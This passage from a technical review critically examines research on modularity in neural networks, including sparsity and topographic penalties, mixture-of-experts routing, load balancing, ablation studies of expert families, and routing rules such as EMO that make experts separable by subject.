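However, visible modules need not have separate tasks. A network trained by this method to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. It got every answer right with all three, but only 15%, 29% or 34% right with one removed, depending on which. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but three reliable voters would still produce the right majority after losing one. It is more likely that each module supplies part of the evidence for every answer, so removing one would not delete a single ability.

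Different random starts also produced different numbers of modules, and adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights noticeably changed the final wiring. A researcher would have to identify the modules again for each trained network.

### How much of the benefit is sparsity

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this training method helps software find circuits in MNIST classifiers. To find neurons that detect closed loops, he ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its activation from a run on an 8, and checked whether the output moved towards the output for the 8. The neurons that moved the output furthest in that direction formed the circuit. He then measured the gap between the circuit's class scores and the full network's.

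| Training | Gap, closed loops | Gap, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| L1 penalty that grows with distance | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Distance penalty and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The last row has the smallest gaps, and Nainani concludes that brain-inspired training gives better circuits. But the plain L1 penalty accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and for straight lines its difference from the full method is well within the margin of error. The penalties also shrink the weights and probably the class scores, which would narrow the gaps even if the circuits were no better.

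The practical gains were small too. Searching for the loop circuit took 94 seconds instead of 95, while the swaps raised the memory needed for training by about half. Nainani also warns that limiting a network to fewer connections might force unrelated features to share neurons, which would make the neurons in these tidy circuits harder to interpret.

If modularity comes mainly from sparsity, a network may not need a layout or preset boundaries. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that penalties on connections were enough to make networks trained on several tasks form functional modules, to a degree that varied with depth. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that scarce resources encourage specialisation. In Filan and colleagues' MNIST networks, an L1 penalty left the weights less clustered than their shuffled copies. That result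 does not necessarily conflict with the others, because those networks had only one task to learn and the test measured their wiring rather than what their parts did.

### Making neighbouring units alike

Topographic training also gives units positions, but it penalises differences between neighbours instead of long connections. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed the units of an image transformer on a grid and added to the loss

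α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring units, wᵢ and wⱼ are their weights, and α sets the strength. They trained the model on 100 classes of photographs, with three runs at each of three strengths.

For a given class, they took the 16 units that respond to it most strongly. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into the network while it processed a different image, and measured how much the output scores changed. The second column below is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random units. The selectivity column is measured for single units and runs from 0 (equally active for all classes) to 1 (active for only one).

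| Strength (α) | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Selectivity of single units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The most active units thus gained influence over the output, while single units became no more selective. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty organises groups of units without making the individual units more selective. This is possible because units with mixed responses can jointly carry one clear signal, as in Saha and colleagues' subspaces. The selectivity score might also miss some improvement, because it is based on whole classes and would not detect that a unit had come to respond only to fur or wheels.

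The evidence that the groups are local is weaker. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by how active they were, regardless of position. Random sets of units are 10.62 apart on average, and even under the strongest penalty the chosen units were only about 6% closer together than that. At α = 0.1, their influence rose by a third with no reliable change in distance, so a move into compact neighbourhoods doesn't seem to explain the increase.

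The headline comparison also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats 60 combinations of class and run as separate observations when they come from only three networks at each penalty strength. When Ranka and colleagues compared the networks themselves, the difference between no penalty and the strongest one was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In a smaller transformer, the relative effect never rose above 1.42, though that model differed in several ways.

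They also looked for a change in superposition by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a longer list of features, most of which are meant to be inactive at any moment. The strongest penalty reduced the number of active features by 11%, but differences in accuracy between the networks could explain much of this. The figure is also hard to interpret because the paper describes an autoencoder limited to 32 active features but reports more than 1,000.

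The copying test shows that 16 units strongly affect the output, but it doesn't measure how selective the group is. For editing, we would also need to know whether ablating the 16 units for one class leaves the other 99 classes intact.

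## What the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models specialise in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are parallel sub-networks with no connections to one another, so they are separated more strictly than a penalty on connections would separate them. Many large language models now contain such layers, which lets researchers study the effects of fixed boundaries in large networks trained mainly to perform well.

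### From competing experts to routed layers

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues tried to stop the interference that arises when one network learns several subtasks. They trained several small networks alongside a gating network, which gives each expert i a share pᵢ of every training case. Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs oᵢ and compared the blend with the right answer d:

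cooperative loss = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal shares output 6 and 14. The blend is 10, so the loss is zero, although neither expert is right. Each has learned to cancel the other's error, and if one changes, the other has to change too. Jacobs and colleagues proposed a loss that makes the experts compete:

competitive loss = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

In the example, this gives 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 16 = 16. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer, and the loss falls when the gating network assigns a case to the expert that handles it best. The experiments used a variant that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.

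"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested mixtures of experts on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The vowels form two overlapping pairs, and each expert could draw only one straight line between vowels. In a typical run, one expert learned to separate the first pair and two others shared the second. The mixtures classified 90% of new speakers' vowels correctly, which was no better than ordinary networks, but they needed only about half as many passes through the data.

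*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used ten vowels and found that the experts' roles depended on the gating network's input. When the gating network received the same sound frequencies as the experts, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children, although nobody had labelled these groups. In one run, one expert handled 84% of the men, and another handled 87% of the children but also 29% of the women.

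*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) made the mixture a layer within a larger network, with up to thousands of experts. In a transformer, the experts usually replace a layer's MLP, and the router makes a separate choice for every token in every such layer:

1. The router multiplies the token's activation vector x by a weight matrix to get a score sᵢ for each expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
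3. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. It multiplies each expert's output by its probability and adds up the results, y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. Some also have shared experts, which process every token and are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and sends each token to six of 64 routed ones.

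Such a layer again blends the outputs of its chosen experts. No expert has to do a complete job alone, because training can lower the loss by having one chosen expert correct another's errors, which Jacobs and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Collapse and the load-balancing loss

Nowlan and Hinton describe two effects of training that reinforce each other. Gradient descent gives a larger share of a case to an expert that does better than average on it, and it improves each expert most on the cases where its share is large, so a small early lead grows. Choosing only the top k experts for each token makes this worse, because an expert that isn't chosen contributes nothing to the output and so gets no training signal from that token. The router may end up sending nearly everything to a few experts while the rest stay undertrained, a failure called expert collapse.

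Jacobs and colleagues used four or eight experts in their vowel experiments, and all but two or three ended up with shares of effectively zero. This did no harm because the task needed only two or three lines. Nowlan and Hinton even attribute part of their system's success on new speakers to the loss of spare experts. In a large language model, though, such a collapse would waste most of the parameters.

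Designers usually prevent collapse by adding a load-balancing loss. The form in *Switch Transformers* (2021) and *ST-MoE* (2022) is

load-balancing loss = α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the training batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives to that expert. The table shows the calculation for four experts, with one expert per token and α left out.

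| Use of the experts | f and P | N Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| One favourite | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 × 0.52 = 2.08 |
| Total collapse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |

Multiplying by N keeps the value at 1 when the experts are used evenly, however many there are. Gradient descent can't adjust fᵢ directly, because fᵢ is a count, but it can lower Pᵢ. The gradient for each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so the penalty acts most strongly on the busiest expert. *ST-MoE* sets α to 0.01, which is large enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main loss.

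The formula contains only totals, so it can't distinguish specialists from generalists. Suppose two experts share 50 French and 50 German sentences. The loss is 1 whether one expert gets all the French and the other all the German, or each gets 25 sentences in each language.

The main loss doesn't reward interpretable roles either. It scores only the route the model took, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* points out, and only by how well the model predicted the next token. An expert that handles half of biology and some French punctuation does as well on this loss as a biology expert if the predictions are equally accurate. Designers who want named roles can train experts on labelled domains, but ordinary training doesn't assign roles.

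*Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) concluded that routing was still random even though the load-balancing loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to less than 0.4%.

Balancing may even discourage readable roles. If a batch contains mostly medical text, an even load requires the router to spread medical text over all the experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes this argument for small batches. It seems weaker for the language model OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many subjects. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) says that balancing every expert in the Yi-Lightning language model was too restrictive, even after careful tuning. Its developers switched to balancing within smaller partitions of the experts.

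### Broad subjects or surface patterns

Researchers at first disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology or coding, or in surface patterns, such as particular words and punctuation. Mixtral's developers compared how the language model routed text from different sources in the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and code. They found little variation between sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more than topic.

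Lasy and colleagues repeated this analysis on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. If legal text makes up 5% of the collection and 10% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 2. Subject specialists would have ratios near zero for most sources and very high ratios for a few. Some experts did have high ratios for code from GitHub or papers from arXiv, but most ratios were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. This is evidence against broad subject experts, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones because the sources are only a rough guide to subjects.

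They also used the F1 score to measure how well surface patterns predict routing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| Basis of the prediction | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The features come from the residual stream before the layer, so they can reflect all the preceding text. The token itself therefore predicts routing fairly well in OLMoE but poorly in gpt-oss-20b, and wider context improves the prediction in both.

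### Experts for narrow tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that both sides of this debate are partly right. In its account, an expert carries out a specific operation, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. The operation may occur in only one domain, but it is much narrower than that domain.

They first compared neurons in experts with neurons in dense layers, which process every token with all their weights. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they picked the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, trained a classifier on that neuron alone, and then repeated this with up to 64 neurons. Classifiers trained on expert neurons often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while those trained on dense layers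 did much worse with one neuron than with several. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Neurons matched single concepts more cleanly in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time.

The comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts) but a dense model only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens had the concept, a classifier that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.95. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from the router's sorting rather than from cleaner neurons.

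To interpret whole experts, researchers collected the 20 passages in which each expert added most to the residual stream and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used the description to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most of the hundreds of descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test. The experts described include ones for chemical suffixes, patent language, Iranian provinces and counties, and the rules of role-playing games.

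Herbst and colleagues then tested the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. Each sentence had a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the later word in its layer, or one of the eight largest. But only eight of the 64 experts process each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which is less often than the 87.5% expected by chance. The router's consistent choice of the expert on matching sentences is better evidence. The researchers didn't switch the experts off in this test, so it doesn't show that the operation would fail without them.

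They also sorted the vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10, which they take as evidence that the experts perform narrow tasks. But using finer groups tends to raise this measure for any expert, because merging groups hides the differences between them.

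### A standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a few experts handle most of the processing in every domain. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. For each layer and domain, they listed the k experts with the highest average router probability. The lists for different domains had an average intersection over union of 0.87 in each model. Two lists of eight score 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight, so the lists were almost the same. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked high in nearly every domain and received between 30% and 70% of the router's probability.

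This seems to conflict with load balancing, which should prevent four of 64 experts from taking 70% of all routing. The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues normally recorded the router's output only at the last token of each question. If all the prompts end the same way, that token is identical in every domain, and the router would pick similar experts for it. A balanced router can still concentrate on a few experts for one kind of token, as long as the others handle the rest of the text.

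In Wang and colleagues' examples from other positions, question words and common words such as "the" and "in" went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They describe the committee as a core for reasoning and syntax, but its members could equally be specialists in common words, which appear in every domain.

Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% when the layer was an early one, 9% when it was in the middle and 3% when it was late. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third, so part of the damage was to the model's ability to give an answer at all. The model clearly needs something these experts provide. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random experts, or other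 experts that are used as often, so the test can't show whether losing those would do as much damage.

### Many unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues start from the pigeonhole principle. If there are more objects than boxes, at least one box must hold more than one object. The narrow topics and constructions in text far outnumber the experts in a layer. If a router sends each of 1,000 topics to one of 64 experts, at least one expert must receive 16 or more topics.

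The principle guarantees that some topics share an expert, but doesn't determine which ones. Similar topics sharing an expert would make it a specialist in something like medicine, while no single name would fit an expert shared by dissimilar topics. Lasy and colleagues call the second case superposed specialisation, and they expect it for the same reason that features share neurons. Topics that rarely occur together hardly interfere, so one expert can learn a separate computation for each.

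The counting argument applies only to single experts. A layer that picks eight of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible combinations, so a combination could have a distinctive role even if none of its members does. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations may be easier to interpret.

To find out which topics share an expert, the researchers took, for each expert, the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that did most to make the router choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer, compared with about 16.6 for random features.

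One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the last part of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

On average, experts fall between a single subject and a random collection of features, but both reference points are doubtful. A medical expert could easily cover several groups, such as anatomy and drugs, so predicting exactly one group is too strict. The random figure assumes groups of equal size. If some groups are much larger than others, random features would fall into fewer than 16.6 groups, and real experts would look less coherent by comparison.

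The high scores Herbst and colleagues report are compatible with mixed experts. Half of their test passages were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67, and they took the positive passages from the expert's strongest contributions. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, so always answering yes would score 0.26, and they took the positive passages from anywhere the router chose the expert.

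| Method of describing experts | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RouterInterp, from features | 0.60 | 0.49 |

An expert may well do one recognisable thing when it contributes most and many other things the rest of the time. Its neurons may each specialise in one topic even if the router sends the expert several unrelated ones. The expert's smaller contributions matter to anyone who wants to delete an ability, because deleting the expert removes those too.

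### Ablating expert families in Command A+

None of these four accounts shows whether a model needs particular experts for particular abilities. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this on Command A+, an open-weight language model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. Each token goes to one shared expert and eight of the 128 routed experts.

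They ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert. For each of mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they chose a family of 16 experts that the router favoured most on that text compared with other text. They pre-registered the six families and their expected roles before ablating anything, so they couldn't choose families based on the ablation results.

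To ablate a family, they set its experts' router scores to minus infinity. The router then chose the next-best experts, so every token still got eight. A family counted as modular if it passed two tests:

- **Random-expert null:** the harm to its own ability or language had to be more than two standard deviations above the average harm from about ten random sets of 16 experts.
- **Selectivity:** the worst harm to another ability or language could be at most a third of the harm to its own. Language families were compared only with other languages, and the other families only with other abilities.

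Salomone and colleagues applied these tests under two rules. The point rule used the measured averages, while under the strict rule a family had to pass even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. They measured harm as the rise in the model's average loss per token, in nats. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

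| Family | Harm to its own | Random-expert threshold | Worst harm elsewhere | Point rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail | fail |
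| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Removing it made the correct Arabic tokens about six times less probable on average. It also noticeably damaged English, making the correct tokens about 1.5 times less probable. Part of that damage may come from losing any 16 experts, since removing random sets of experts also did harm.

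Three families qualify under the point rule, but two of the results were very close. Spanish passed the selectivity test by 0.002 and code failed it by 0.009.

The verdicts also depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured harm. They measured accuracy on tasks and the likelihood of a problem's text, of its correct solution, and of text in each language. The language text came from FLoRes-200 passages and Wikipedia articles, and the table shows the Wikipedia results. The Spanish family looked selective on FLoRes-200, but removing it also harmed Arabic on Wikipedia.

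The mathematics family looked selective when measured by the likelihood of correct solutions, but removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 on a general exam. Removing the code family didn't change accuracy on programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics problems by 0.62. The accuracy tests were small, with 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 exam questions, so the 16-point drop in mathematics amounts to four problems.

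Salomone and colleagues suggest that a router can easily separate surface properties such as Arabic's script and vocabulary, while abilities such as mathematics and code share computations. But Chinese also has its own script, and its family failed both rules.

The main test used a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights, and a repeat used the uncompressed model. In the repeat, Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule, with 1.81 nats of harm to its own language. Spanish now narrowly failed the point rule.

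Qwen3-30B-A3B served as a positive control because earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and for tasks in it. The same method of choosing experts gave an intersection over union of 0.60 between languages and only 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+ the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. These figures describe routing, so the control tests how well the method finds families but doesn't test the ablation test. There was also no negative control, meaning a model known to have no modules, so we don't know how often the ablation test would find modules that don't exist.

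The experiment may also miss some modularity because of how it defines a family. Salomone and colleagues identify each expert by a single number (the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86) and apply the ablation in every layer, which suggests that a family is the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 30 in the next, so such a family would mix specialists with unrelated experts. Choosing 16 experts separately in each layer might give more selective results.

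The test also covers only one model, with a single run of each measurement. It can't establish whether ordinary training is responsible for the lack of modules. Comparing a standard model with EMO, which uses a different routing rule, is a better way to answer that question.

### Routing statistics and causal importance

To shrink a model, engineers often delete the experts that look least important in routing statistics. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict how much a token's prediction depends on an expert. The statistics were how often the router chooses the expert, its average router weight when chosen, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

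They examined five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer. For each combination, they took 200 token positions and ranked the active experts at each by that statistic. They then ablated the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts separately and compared the rise in loss. If a statistic tracks importance, ablating the highest-ranked expert should usually do more harm.

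No combination passed the significance tests. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign often changed from layer to layer.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for that token. In OLMoE's last layer this produced a difference of 0.231 standard deviations, which they take as proof that the method can detect a real effect. But the control is hardly stronger than a result they dismissed as noise. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the variability of activations gave a difference of 0.222 and passed one significance test, but they rejected it because a second test gave p = 0.036. The control's p-value on that second test was 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions per combination, the tests could easily have missed small effects. The audit therefore supports the weaker conclusion that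 routing statistics are at best a poor guide to which expert matters for a given token.

Another experiment helps explain why deleting experts by these statistics can still work. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight experts active for a token, at one layer of OLMoE at a time, starting with those with the highest router weights. In the five layers they tested from the first ten, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, so almost any rule for choosing experts would look safe there. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Even then, the median rise was below 0.02 nats, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase.

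In Command A+, too, heavy use was a poor guide to importance. When Salomone and colleagues switched off up to 32 of the experts most widely shared between kinds of text, accuracy on the general exam fell gradually, by only about 11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw a collapse after switching off a committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The models and tests differ, and controls that switch off random experts would be needed to tell whether the committee matters more.

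Removing an expert to edit a model may hardly change the average loss and still ruin the few predictions that depend on that expert. It may also fail to remove the intended ability, because other experts or the residual stream can supply what is missing. An editor would have to test for both problems on the abilities in question, since neither can be determined from which inputs the router sends to the expert.

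## Changing the routing rule so that experts form separable groups

An ordinary router chooses experts for each token separately, and the training objective doesn't reward sending tokens on the same subject to the same experts. Several research teams have changed the routing rule or the loss to encourage experts to form separate groups, while training still determines what each expert does.

### One pool of experts per document

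Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, start from the observation that the words in one document usually concern one subject. During training, their router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to choose its experts from that pool. Nobody labels the documents by subject. The pool is

D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σ pₜ

where pₜ holds the router's probabilities for token t, T is the number of tokens in the document and d is the size of the pool. The router sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and then picks the top k for each token as usual.

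Here is an invented document of two tokens, with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send token 2 to expert 4. Under the pool rule, token 2's probabilities become 0.22 for expert 1 and 0.78 for expert 2, so the router sends it to expert 2, which then learns from it.

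The pool size used in training affects accuracy. A model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts available, but only 33.6% with all 128 and 29.6% with eight. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all 127 that the router can choose from. A model trained this way scored 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with all 128 and 33.7% with eight. The average pool contains just over half of the experts, so the restriction on a typical document is fairly loose.

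The pool rule also conflicts with the usual load-balancing loss, which many systems compute over the few documents that one processor handles at a time. With so few documents, the loss pushes each document's tokens to spread over all the experts, as Lasy and colleagues warned, while the pool rule pushes them toward the same experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead count expert use across all the processors. Medical articles, for example, can then use a small group of experts as long as other documents use the rest. *EMO* (2026), a shorter account by Ai2, which released the model, describes the two pressures as complementary when expert use is counted this way. Training was unstable with the local version of the loss.

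### Deleting most of the experts

The main test used a model with 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data.

For each subject in MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, some example questions were run through the model, and the experts in each layer were ranked by their average router probability. The highest-ranked experts were kept and the rest were deleted. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when 25% of the experts were kept and by about 3 points when 12.5% were kept. The standard model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

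The table gives EMO's scores on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The last column is for a model trained in the standard way for a trillion tokens, then with the pool rule for a final 50 billion.

| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

With 16 experts, EMO keeps about five sixths of its advantage over guessing. A fall of 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely better than guessing. The last column is encouraging for anyone with an existing model, because changing about 5% of the training produced a good part of the benefit.

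The choice of experts matters, since random subsets soon did no better than guessing. But a single question with a few worked examples was enough to find a good subset.

The averages leave out the "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects. In a shorter training run, small subsets of EMO did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, but matched or beat those models on specific subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasonably take the weaker result as evidence that different subjects rely on different experts. It also means that small subsets are a poor choice for general use.

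The EMO paper describes the full model as matching the standard one, but it scored lower on four of five sets of benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 12.0% against 13.9%. On five tasks that require written answers, it averaged 57.9 against 59.7, and on two other sets it was 0.8 points behind. On MMLU it was 0.4 points ahead. EMO was also behind on the same four sets in the shorter runs, so the difference is probably real, though small.

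These tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that deleting the group would remove that subject and spare the rest, which selectivity requires. The groups for biology and law may both include experts that handle ordinary grammar, and deleting those would harm performance on every subject. The other 112 experts may also encode some knowledge of biology. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children, but they don't report trying it. They did fine-tune a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model, which improved but didn't perform as well as the fine-tuned group on its own.

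### From parts of speech to subjects

To see what the groups had in common, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and clustered the tokens by their router probabilities. EMO's clusters were subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's were types of word such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In Ai2's example of a health article, nearly all the tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, while in the standard model the article's largest cluster is one for possessives and definite articles.

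Some of this follows from the rule, which makes the tokens of a document share experts. But the rule doesn't require two health articles to use the same pool, so a second test is more informative. The researchers took web pages that a separate project had sorted into 24 subjects and compared average expert use for each pair of subjects, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. In the standard model, most pairs scored above 0.6. In EMO, most scored below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects were more alike than unrelated ones. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

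### Rewarding confident and varied routing

A designer can also leave the router free and add a loss that rewards separation. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, use the mutual information between tokens and experts, which they write as the difference between two entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one option is certain and, for two equally likely options, 0.69 nats. The loss is

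average entropy of the router's choice for one input − entropy of the experts' overall use

The table shows its value for two experts.

| Routing | Entropy per input | Entropy of overall use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input split evenly | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Every input to expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the inputs to each expert, with certainty | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The loss is therefore lowest when the router is confident about each input but uses both experts equally. An ordinary load-balancing loss would be the same for the first and third rows. However, the mutual-information loss does not depend on which inputs share an expert.

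Shen and colleagues found that expert use differed more between kinds of text in their model than in one trained with an ordinary load-balancing loss, while the two models performed about equally well. They then fine-tuned their model on Python code with a loss that favours using few experts. Afterwards, they could delete 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the model's score on programming problems.

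They compared this with deleting whole layers, but not with deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method, it did no better than a standard model, and performance fell sharply once fewer than 40% of the experts remained. This is probably because the loss treats each token as a separate input. A router that always sends prepositions to one expert and names to another makes confident, balanced assignments, so it achieves a low loss without separating subjects. Routing this way can't satisfy EMO's rule, because nearly every document contains both prepositions and names.

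ModuleFormer is also a clear case of leakage through a router. Shen and colleagues froze the existing experts, added new ones and trained these on Vietnamese text. The score on a test of factual knowledge in Vietnamese rose from 58.4% to 68.0%, but the English score fell from 80.9% to 74.5%. They attribute such losses to the router sending some of the old language to the new experts. A penalty on the router's new weights reduced the English loss to 2.2 points but also halved the gain in Vietnamese.

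### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun apply the same two entropy terms to image classifiers, in a method called Sparse Competitive Modules. An image classifier receives a whole picture as one input, so it can't lower the loss by sorting individual words.

The method has no separate router. It divides a layer into blocks of neurons and computes each block's energy, the length of its activation vector. A block with activations 3 and 4 has an energy of √(9 + 16) = 5, and one with activations 0 and 3 has an energy of 3. A softmax turns these energies into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The sharpness term lowers the entropy of these probabilities for each image, and the balance term raises the entropy of their average over many images. The method then sets every block except the strongest to zero, during both training and use, so classification errors change only the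 winning block's weights in that layer.

In the version that Rossigneux and Haroun mainly report, the blocks also compete for neurons, because a block can grow only if others shrink. This raised the mutual information between class and module from 0.41 to 0.64 nats without much effect on accuracy.

They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with four modules in the second of three hidden layers (fc2). For the networks without routing, they recorded which block responded most strongly.

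| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information between class and module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.8% | 0.649 |

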